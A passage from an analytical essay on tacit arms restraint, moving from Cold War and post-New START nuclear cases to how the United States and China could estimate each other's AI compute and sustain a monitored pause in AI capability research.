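Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several cases. Iraq obstructed inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful arms limits of that period covered only large warships, which each side could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from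 outside.

Those agreements were treaties, however. The trade-off is an argument against inspectors, and a treaty can do without them just as a tacit agreement does. Without inspectors, either kind of agreement can cover only weapons that a rival can count on its own. The model also has no false alarms, so it leaves out one of the main benefits of inspection, clearing an innocent state.

### Starting small

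A state that tries a small, temporary cut loses little if its rival keeps building. In the earlier example, it lost a tenth as much as it would have from a deep, lasting cut. A treaty usually requires a larger commitment at the start, and governments may spend years making sure that it is safe.

Small cuts are hard to detect. If the difference between two estimates of a rival's arsenal has a typical error of 70 launchers, a real cut of 40 will look like an increase 28 per cent of the time. Gestures that sacrifice little also reveal little about motives, since in Kydd's model of reassurance an expansionist state would make them too.

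A government can drop a tacit policy overnight without telling anyone, so its rival may keep spare warheads and factories ready, which limits how far either side can safely cut. The 1972 treaty on missile defences, by contrast, required six months' notice of withdrawal, so each side could expect some warning.

### What access and talk can add

Inspectors can see what satellites cannot. From outside, a missile with one warhead looks much like a missile with several, but under New START each side could visit the other's bases and count the warheads on a chosen missile. Exchanging data can also correct the steady bias that is so harmful under proportional response, as exchanging test yields did for seismic monitoring.

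Talks can help even without inspections if the states are unsure of each other's motives. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) study two governments that choose at the same time whether to build weapons. The table gives one government's payoffs.

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Government builds** | −*c* | *µ* − *c* |
| **Government holds back** | −*d* | 0 |

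Here *c* is a government's cost of building, which only that government knows; *d* is the loss from falling behind; and *µ* is the gain from getting ahead. A government whose cost is below *µ* will build regardless of what its rival does. Any other government would hold back if it were sure that its rival would too.

Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, *d* is 10 and *µ* is 0.1. Only one government in 80 is certain to build. But the small risk of meeting one is enough to make a government with a cost of 0.2 build as well. That raises the risk for governments with slightly higher costs, and the fear spreads until every government builds. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this always happens if

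F(c) × d ≥ c

for every possible cost, where *F*(*c*) is the share of governments whose cost is *c* or less.

In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium with talk, each government first sends a non-binding message, either conciliatory or aggressive. Governments with fairly low costs send the aggressive message, and all others send the conciliatory one, including the few that intend to build anyway. After two aggressive messages both hold back, and after one of each both build. After two conciliatory messages, governments with high costs hold back, because a rival with fairly low costs, which might have frightened them, would have sent the aggressive message. With the numbers above, neither side builds 62 per cent of the time, whereas without talk both always build. If *µ* is 0.01, the figure is 85 per cent.

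Talk works only if most governments prefer mutual restraint, so it would not help in a prisoner's dilemma. Baliga and Sjöström add that talk cannot solve a problem caused by an imperfect warning system. They also describe how a government can abuse talks. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one, and he signed treaties he did not intend to respect.

Downs and colleagues list several sources of uncertainty. Negotiation helps most with poor intelligence, if it brings access, and with accidents and misunderstandings, which a government can explain. It helps least with deliberate deception.

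### Why good compliance can mislead

States seem to comply with most of the treaties they sign. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned that this may be weak evidence of what treaties achieve. A state can easily comply with a treaty that requires little more than it would have done anyway. Deeper changes make cheating more tempting, so a treaty that requires them needs stronger enforcement.

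The yearly payoff from the trial-cut example, 10*x* − 8*y* − *x*²/2, shows how quickly the difficulty grows. Suppose both states agree to build *s* fewer launchers a year than their best rate of 10, and to return to that rate for ever if either cheats. A cheat gains *s*²/2 once and then loses 8*s* − *s*²/2 every year. Cheating therefore does not pay if the weight on next year's payoff is at least

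s / 16.

A cut of one launcher holds if the weight is just over 6 per cent, while a cut of eight needs 50 per cent, so perfect compliance with cuts of one launcher would not show that the same governments could sustain a cut of eight.

Fearon argues that governments have no reason to negotiate seriously if they expect that nobody could enforce the result, so the treaties we observe come mostly from the easier cases. Historical comparisons of treaties with tacit restraint are unreliable for this reason, and also because failed tacit offers may leave no record.

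### The reductions of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical (battlefield) ones from its ships and attack submarines. The Congressional Research Service put the cuts at about 2,150 warheads for artillery and Lance missiles, plus about 500 withdrawn from ships, submarines and naval aircraft. Bush asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps, and eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced that it would. By contrast, the two countries had just spent nine years negotiating the first START treaty on long-range weapons.

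This is the best real example supporting several of the claims above. The two governments did not have to agree on definitions or trade one class of weapon for another, and neither admitted inspectors. But like Garwin's plan, it combined action with a public invitation.

The two governments may also have wanted the cuts for their own sake. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and both governments had reason to worry that Moscow would lose control of small warheads scattered across a collapsing country. American short-range missiles in Europe had little purpose after German reunification. The exchange is therefore weaker evidence about whether tacit bargaining can restrain a rival that is eager to build.

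The cuts came with no inspections or exchange of numbers. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ranged from about 15,000 to almost 22,000 warheads, a gap more than twice the size of the American reduction. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a senior State Department official, said that Russia had not entirely kept its promises. Russian officials replied that the cuts were voluntary and that Russia did not have to report on them. Neither side could prove its case because there was no agreed starting figure.

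The 1991 exchange quickly removed thousands of tactical weapons that no treaty had covered, but it left the United States unsure how many remained. These weapons are still in dispute. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, called Russia's lead in them an "intolerable disadvantage."

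### After New START

New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. The previous September, President Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied. When the treaty lapsed, Trump said he wanted a new and better one. An information paper from NIPP (2026), Payne's institute, quotes his complaint that the old treaty was badly negotiated and "grossly violated", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio's statement that Russia had stopped implementing it in 2023.

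Six days after New START expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the treaty's limits for as long as it saw the United States doing so, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. He added that the Americans seemed in no hurry to abandon them. This response rule is close to a pure case of tacit bargaining, with the old treaty's limit as the alarm level. Russia could state the rule in one sentence only because negotiators had spent years defining what counts as a deployed warhead.

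The United States and Russia must now judge each other's forces largely from outside, which can work for detecting large changes. Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that, although Russia had suspended its part in the treaty in 2023, the United States could still assess "with high confidence" that Russia had made no large-scale move above the limits in 2024. American officials could not rule out a small excess.

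The sealed submarine tubes show how hard smaller changes are to interpret. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported within a week of the expiry that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. In October, Howard (2026), a Navy officer, wrote in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* that 20 of the 24 tubes on each boat remained in operation, the same number as under the treaty. Both could be true if the Navy had filled operational tubes that it had left empty. The details matter because reopening all 56 sealed tubes on the 14 boats could in principle add 784 warheads, about half the old limit, at the maximum of 14 warheads per missile given by TWZ.

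American silence made Russia's offer less useful. If Washington had said it was holding back in return, Moscow could have checked this against what it saw. Instead, Russian leaders had to guess whether the United States was restraining itself or just had not decided what to build. By July, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026), deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov was saying that Washington had chosen an arms race by refusing to observe the limits voluntarily. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

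In June Ryabkov said that hotlines still worked and that older agreements on missile launches and large strategic exercises remained in force, as Kunitsyna reported in *Рябков заявил о сохранении элементов стратегической стабильности с США*. These arrangements lower the risk that one side will mistake a test for an attack, but they do not help either side count the other's warheads.

A replacement treaty is not close. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association. The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect arms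 control talks to resume (RIA Novosti, *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям*, 2026).

Even if both sides have stayed below the old limits, tacit bargaining may not be the reason. Loading warheads and reopening tubes take time and money, and Russia has been fighting an expensive war. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief U.S. negotiator of New START, told the Senate in February that Russia could quickly pull ahead if both sides began adding warheads. If she is right, the United States has a reason to hold back even if it expects nothing in return.

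The next large change in American forces will be just as hard to interpret. The Navy plans to replace its 14 Ohio-class submarines, built with 336 missile tubes in total, with 12 new ones that will have 192. Howard calls this the largest cut in sea-based launch capacity in American history and wants the Navy to make up the loss. Russia could see the cut as restraint, although it results from the number and design of the new submarines and does not depend on Russia's actions.

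## How well rivals can observe each other's AI compute

Two governments that wanted to restrain each other's AI programmes without a treaty would need some measure of each other's capacity to track. The obvious candidate is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. No treaty sets rules for counting compute like those New START set for counting warheads. Analysts mostly measure it in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's maximum number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100 chip, which is about 1,979 trillion.

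### What shows from outside

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres around the world, explains its approach in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. AI chips give off so much heat that most data centres need rows of cooling units on the roof or beside the building. Analysts identify the type of unit, count them, and work out from their size and fans how much heat each can remove. They then calculate

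IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of what the server and network use.

For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where Epoch AI had other reference values, its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of them. The group thinks 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, though equipment specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of 2. These figures may overstate the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit the reference values and most of its sites are in the United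 States, where owners have little reason to disguise them.

Misidentifying the equipment causes bigger errors. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor fans, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Rivals can separately check their estimates against a data center's power supply. Backup generators stand in rows outside, and the air-quality permits that American companies need for them often state their capacity. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates of each building's total power from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Other countries publish fewer permits, and Chinese substations are often indoors. China can therefore probably estimate the power capacity of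 a new American site more accurately than the United States can estimate that of a new Chinese one.

Satellite images can't show the chips inside a data center, and Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that they reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they consume. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by the Federation of American Scientists, cites this argument but suggests that images may still allow broad estimates of capacity. The study compared images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee with the companies' announcements and found discrepancies that made it unsafe to rely on official timelines alone.

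### The Horinger estimate

In November 2026, Cottier and Bye estimated in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The table shows how they reached this figure, with some details from *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in Epoch AI's directory.

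| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Which buildings hold AI chips?** | Four | Seen: dense cooling equipment, which the campus's North zone lacks |
| **How much power can they use?** | 286 MW | Calculated from the cooling units |
| **Which are running?** | Three | Seen: coloured blurs left by moving fans, vapour over a cooling tower, parked cars |
| **How full are they?** | About 76%, so 170 MW in use | Reported occupancy rate for the whole district |
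| **Which chips do they hold?** | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | Inferred from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming chips start work four months after sale |
| **How much compute is that?** | 81,000 H100-equivalents | Huawei's disclosures, which put a 910C at about 0.76 of an H100 |

Cottier and Bye give a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. If the only error were in the power estimate, and it were typical of Epoch AI's sites, the interval would be roughly 53,000 to 125,000. The assumptions about what is inside the buildings therefore add considerable uncertainty, especially on the low side.

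Colossus 2's capacity is about 14 times the central estimate for Horinger. If the Colossus 2 figure is exact, Horinger could have 3 to 12 per cent of its capacity. A rival could safely conclude that Horinger is much smaller, but could not tell from a single estimate this imprecise whether Horinger had grown by half.

The comparison also doesn't measure the gap between the two countries. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but a country can spread its chips over many smaller sites.

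The directory entry also shows how quickly an estimate can go out of date. Horinger had about 19,000 H100-equivalents in operation on 5 March 2026 and 81,000 by 18 August. An observer still relying on a picture from March would have underestimated the site's compute in August by a factor of more than four. Epoch AI's timeline for the site has no entries between June 2025 and March 2026.

Construction gives early warning. Workers began clearing the land at Horinger in October 2023, twenty months before the first building started running. But an observer who sees a building go up still has to guess when it will be ready. The Admiralty guessed wrong about German battleships in 1909. In February 2025, one Horinger building was structurally complete and another lacked only some cooling towers. The structurally complete one was running by June, but Epoch AI did not judge the other to be running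 until May 2026.

### Sites that escape notice

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that large data centres are hard to hide because of their massive chillers. There seems to be no published estimate of the largest site a determined government could conceal. The nearest guide is the size below which researchers begin to miss sites that nobody is hiding. The Federation of American Scientists puts the lower limit for its kind of analysis at 50 to 100 MW, because smaller data centres may occupy ordinary buildings in cities. Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute.

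A 100 MW site is small compared with Colossus 2 but not compared with Horinger. It would hold about 48,000 H100-equivalents if it used Huawei's chips and had the same compute per megawatt as Horinger. It would hold about 120,000 H100-equivalents, more than Horinger has now, if it used Nvidia's B200 chips, which are each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s and draw up to 1.2 kilowatts. The site would cost $3.8 billion by Epoch AI's rule of thumb.

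Chips have to be manufactured, however, so an observer can compare the chips sold with the chips in known data centres. In early December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's working AI compute, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the rest is probably not secret, because the database leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and Epoch has not yet looked everywhere. But the remainder is so large and uncertain that this comparison cannot reveal a hidden site. One per cent of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2025 was about 160,000 H100-equivalents, or twice the compute at Horinger.

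### Smuggled parts and rented chips

Sales records show how many chips exist more reliably than they show which country has them. A chip sold legally to a company in a third country and then smuggled across a border still appears in the world total, but is attributed to the wrong country. Smuggled components are harder to account for because no one records the chips made from them.

According to Epoch AI, Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of it as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which implies that Huawei's output will be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch also estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply, its output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. An American observer who missed the smuggling would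 underestimate Huawei's output by a factor of 11 but would still correctly conclude that Nvidia was far ahead.

Rented compute is a much larger unknown. Chinese companies can use chips in foreign data centres over the internet, and the cloud companies that own the chips do not publish how much they rent to each customer. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The article starts with the roughly 16 million held by the main American cloud companies and considers how much could be left for Chinese customers after American AI developers have rented their share. Even the lower estimate is eight times Horinger's capacity, and the difference between the two estimates is more than seven times the capacity of Colossus 2.

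*Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site ServerNews citing the South China Morning Post, gives about 1 million for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That is near the bottom of the range, but already more than twelve times the compute at Horinger.

Data centers are already visible by satellite, but more pictures would not show who is using them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses compute unless cloud companies must check their customers' identities. The United States could require this of its own companies, but China has no comparable way to learn which American developers rent from which cloud companies.

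### From buildings to working chips

A finished data centre may stand partly empty for months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* assumes that chips go into use three months after they are sold. On that assumption, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, and a longer delay would reduce that number.

Working chips also deliver less than their rated output. H100-equivalents don't reflect this, because they compare only the maximum speeds on manufacturers' data sheets. If one country's chips fail more often or work together less well than its rival's, a count in H100-equivalents will overstate its relative computing power.

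### Who uses the chips, and for what

Chips used to answer customers' questions look the same from outside as chips used to train a stronger model. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, so most of the world's AI compute was used for something other than these three companies' work.

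The company that owns a data centre may not be the one using it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that SpaceX rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, so a rival that judged SpaceX's own AI programme by the size of its data centres would overestimate it. Cloud companies own nearly all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the choice of what to count as a developer's own use can change its total by about 10 to 25 per cent, before any measurement error.

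Even a developer's research compute is a poor guide to the size of its next model. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A rival counting chips could not tell whether the developer was spending a year on experiments or preparing for one very large training run.

Developers can fill this gap themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their compute. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and check such figures. This remedy is awkward for tacit bargaining because it relies on the kind of statements and access that a treaty would otherwise provide.

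### From compute to capability

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which did better than GPT-4.5 on a range of tests even though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how fast this happens. They combined the results of 38 tests into one capability score, *C*, and assumed that

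C = k log F + b,

where *F* is the number of operations used in training, *k* is the benefit of extra computing and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, since models in the same family share a training recipe. They then calculated how fast *b* had risen among the best models of each period. With *k* at 0.168 and *b* rising by 0.297 a year, the computing needed to reach a given score falls each year by a factor of

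exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

This result makes it possible to express an error in compute as a length of time. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* a year, an estimate of compute that is wrong by a factor of *R* is equivalent to

12 × ln R / ln g

months of algorithmic progress. The table gives the result for several rates. The last column compares the two ends of the confidence interval for Horinger, which differ by a factor of 3.9.

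| Yearly gain in efficiency | 20% error | Twofold error | Horinger's whole interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2×** | 3.2 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| **3×** | 2.0 months | 7.6 months | 15 months |
| **6×** | 1.2 months | 4.6 months | 9 months |
| **50×** | 0.6 months | 2.1 months | 4 months |

Epoch AI's power estimates are usually accurate to within a factor of 1.4. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the central rate, an error of that size equals a little over two months of progress. An observer who did not know whether a rival's methods were six months ahead of its own or six months behind could be wrong by a factor of about 2.4 in either direction. Beyond a certain point, a government would therefore learn more by finding out about a rival's algorithms than by counting the rival's cooling towers more carefully.

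The rate is very uncertain. The three Llama families gave central estimates of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range ran from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the result of 20 but could not explain it. An earlier study put the rate at about 3, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses that figure to argue that inspectors would have to monitor more and more compute, because each year a smaller cluster could train an equally capable model.

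The benefit of a new method may also depend on the size of the training run. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a technique that saves only 10 per cent in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If many advances work this way, a small hidden site would gain less from them than the conversion above suggests.

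### Anthropic's correction

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Anthropic said that outside estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), adds that developers usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that publishing them would have some downside for the company.

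Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), first estimated that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 series with about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute, then halved that figure to 25,000 within hours. His estimate rested partly on how large a model Anthropic could serve at a profit, which required guesses about how efficiently its chips ran. He also pointed out that a claim about "most" models allows for the strongest ones to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

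The correction concerns single training runs, not the number of chips Anthropic can use, so it does not show that counts of data centres are too high. It does suggest that small sites matter more. The 100 MW example site above, with 48,000 H100-equivalents, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month if its chips ran at 40 per cent of maximum speed. But a developer would first need to know the method, and finding it may take many times more computing than the final run. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

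A rival could judge a developer by its models instead of its compute, but it would see them late. Kaplan's data include pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). In August Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, about the same as the 0.237 of its best public model in December. By November its best internal model had reached 0.225.

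Public test scores are also an unreliable sign that AI progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress and found that their method usually detected it within two or three months. When they simulated steady progress, the method still reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average.

### Which errors are random, biased or late

| What the observer estimates | Main kind of error | Direction or size |
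|---|---|---|
| **Power of a visible site** | Random | Usually within a factor of 1.4 |
| **Chips inside it** | Partly biased | The same assumptions about occupancy and chip type recur at many sites |
| **A country's total** | Biased | Too low if small sites or smuggled chips go unseen |
| **Compute that Chinese companies rent** | Biased | Missing from counts of sites in China; the true amount is uncertain by a factor of 13 |
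| **Date a site starts work** | Late | Three or four months by assumption, longer if images are rare |
| **Compute in one training run** | Biased | Too high in Anthropic's case |
| **Efficiency of a rival's algorithms** | Biased and late | Unknown until the rival releases a model or publishes its methods |

Random errors matter least for a country's total, because they partly cancel when the sites are added together. If an observer estimated the power of twenty sites of similar size, and the errors were independent, the sum would usually be within about 8 per cent of the truth. An error in the assumed number of chips per megawatt would not cancel, because it would affect every site.

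As with missile counts, a steady bias does less harm to a state that watches for changes. If a rival always keeps half its compute in sites too small to notice, the observer can still see the visible half double when the total does. But a rival that wanted to build up in secret would change the bias by moving its new chips into small buildings or renting them abroad. It would then appear restrained while its total compute kept growing.

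## What the models imply for restraint in AI compute

In most of the models, a government decides how much to build and builds only because of its rival. But companies make many of the decisions about AI compute, and they build to serve customers, so data centres would go up even if the United States and China trusted each other completely. Data centres are also slow to build.

### Matching, partial matching and alarm levels

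Commercial growth affects a proportional response in much the same way as a steady overestimate. Suppose customers' demand would lead companies in each country to add *c* chips a year, and each government arranges a further buildup equal to a fraction *k* of everything the rival added. In the long run each country's yearly buildup *m* satisfies

m = c + km, so m = c/(1 − k).

Each country builds at twice the commercial rate if *k*, the share of its rival's building that it matches, is 0.5, and at five times the commercial rate if *k* is 0.8. If both match in full, the buildup grows without limit. To avoid this, each government would have to respond only to building that commercial demand does not explain, but it cannot observe how much of the building that is. If each tries this but underestimates the other's commercial demand by 200,000 chips a year, and *k* is 0.8, each country ends up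 adding 800,000 more chips a year than its commercial demand requires.

The unit of measurement matters too, because the two countries' sites differ so much in size. If China doubled Horinger, the United States could match the number of chips added by expanding Colossus 2 by 7 per cent. If the United States matched the percentage increase instead, it would double Colossus 2 and add more than a million H100-equivalents.

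Tit-for-tat is slow if the reply is a new data centre, since building it and installing the chips might take until two years after the rival's move. A government that gives payoffs a year away a weight of 0.9 gives payoffs two years away a weight of 0.81, which is above the two thirds required for tit-for-tat to deter cheating. With a yearly weight of 0.8, the two-year weight is 0.64, which is too low. A government that expects AI to change the balance of power within a few years may well give later payoffs that little weight.

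A state could reply faster by moving chips it already has from serving customers to research. But its rival could not see this from outside, and a punishment that the rival does not notice gives it no reason to stop. Partial replies are also hard to recognise. A state can fill half a data centre, though it cannot build half a submarine, but satellite images show only the building, not the empty racks inside.

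Ordinary growth would soon set off an alarm fixed at one level of compute. If compute doubles every six months, a rival passes a level 50 per cent above its present total in three and a half months without any change of policy. The alarm level therefore has to rise with the growth that the observer expects. Even then, if the rival's companies double their compute every five months instead of the expected six, the rival will pass a level 50 per cent above the expected path after about a year and a half.

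Private ownership complicates restraint because a government that wants it may not be able to make companies comply. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says the developers are also competing fiercely with one another. It doubts that key groups will take up the idea of slowing down until one of the two governments makes it a priority. The rival may also not distinguish a company's plans from its government's. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

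If data centres earn enough money, a state may prefer both sides building to both holding back, which game theorists call deadlock. Governments might find it easier to let commercial building continue and limit only the research that makes AI more capable.

### Gan's model of a pause

The economist Li Gan models a limit of this kind in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Two countries agree to stop research that makes AI more capable, but they continue safety research and serve customers with a growing stock of chips. Either country can secretly resume the capability research. The table shows how Gan calculates one country's payoff. Survival adds 1, and strategic control adds 4, which the countries share equally unless one breaks out of the agreement alone. Development subtracts 0.8 and pausing subtracts 0.2.

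| Outcome | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| **Only this country advances, and the rival does not respond** | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| **Both advance** | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| **Only the rival advances** | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Monitors discover a secret programme at random, at an average rate of *m* discoveries a month, so it stays hidden through a response window of *w* months with probability e^(−mw). If they discover it in time, the other country resumes development too, because 1.0 is better than 0.6. Cheating then does not pay if

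1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5, or m ≥ 0.383/w.

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from a mutual pause, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

Gan calculates the window from how long a country six months behind would take to catch up with a paused leader. At first this follower gets 81 per cent of its progress from methods that spread from the leader. As the gap closes, there is less left to learn from the leader, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. But the stock of chips doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips to use.

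| Month of the pause | Response window | Discoveries needed per month | Average time to discovery | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 31 months | 1.64 |
| **6** | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 27 months | 1.49 |
| **12** | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 22 months | 1.30 |
| **18** | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 19 months | 1.04 |
| **24** | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 15 months | 0.70 |

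After month 18.9 the payoff falls below 1.0, and both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The next table shows how this date changes with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| **None** | 18.9 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | Cannot start |
| **The leader needs two months to resume** | 10.9 |
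| **Compute doubles every three months** | 10.9 |
| **Both do the same verified safety research** | 25.5 |
| **Follower relies more on its own research and catches up in 7.6 months** | 2.5 |
| **Follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind** | Cannot start |
| **Equal rivals, if a 12-month lead would be decisive** | 12.4 |
| **Equal rivals, if a six-month lead would be decisive** | Cannot start |

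Rivals with similar amounts of compute have less time to respond. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Gan chose the inputs as illustrations and says no evidence guides the values of survival and control, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The model also describes an agreed pause, in which monitors report truthfully to both sides. The shrinking of the window depends less on the exact numbers, because it results from growth in compute. If neither country added chips, Gan's equations would give a constant window of about 15 months, longer than the 12 months at the start of the example, because the follower would also gain no chips while catching up. Restraint in building, which a rival can partly see, could therefore give both countries more time to catch a breach of restraint in research, which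 is mostly hidden.

### If each state has only its own intelligence

In a tacit pause, each state would have to discover cheating on its own. With Gan's payoffs, the average time to discovery can be at most *w*/0.383, or about 31 months for a 12-month window and about 16 months for a six-month one. These limits look easy to meet because discovery may come, on average, long after the breakout has succeeded.

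Independent sources also help, because their rates of discovery add. Two sources that would each take five years on average to find a secret programme would together take two and a half. States already pay for intelligence on their rivals, so the cost of monitoring might not end a tacit pause. If national intelligence would take 20 months on average to find a secret programme, it would deter cheating until about month 16.

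A secret programme could use existing data centres, which would make it hard to detect. Satellite images would show the same buildings and cooling units as before, so discovery would depend on informants, intercepted messages or stolen files. Probably nobody outside the intelligence services knows whether these methods would take 16 months or 16 years to expose the programme.

Gan's model leaves out false discoveries of cheating, which would make a pause harder to sustain. If each state wrongly concluded once every five years on average that the other had cheated, and any such conclusion ended the pause, 55 per cent of pauses meant to last two years would end early. A state might also keep a discovery secret to protect its source, and its rival would then mistake the response for an unprovoked breach.

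### Whether a powerful state can reassure its rival

Patell and Guest look at a later stage, when one country is about to gain an overwhelming lead. They define restraint as not using that lead to threaten another country's survival. In their model, State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal, and State B then decides whether to attack before A gets its lead. If B attacks, each side loses *c*. If B waits, A can exploit its lead, in which case an aggressive A gains *V* and B loses a larger amount, *L*.

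A signal can reassure B if it makes exploitation unprofitable. For example, A might make a public promise and lose *m* in reputation if it broke it. If *m* is at least *V*, even an aggressive A will hold back, so B does not need to know which type it faces. But *V* could be enormous, and a dominant state may not care much what others think of it.

Losses that A would suffer whatever it does later do not show B that A is restrained. An aggressive A has the most to gain from avoiding an attack, so it will accept any loss that a restrained A would accept. In Kydd's example of reassurance, too, an expansionist state imitated restraint when the later stakes were high enough. If A cancels a data centre, it loses the revenue whether or not it turns aggressive later, so in this model the loss is not evidence of restraint. The cancellation might still reassure B by delaying A's lead.

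A deposit works better, provided it is worth at least *V* and A recovers it only by holding back. For example, the United States could keep many of its chips in another country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

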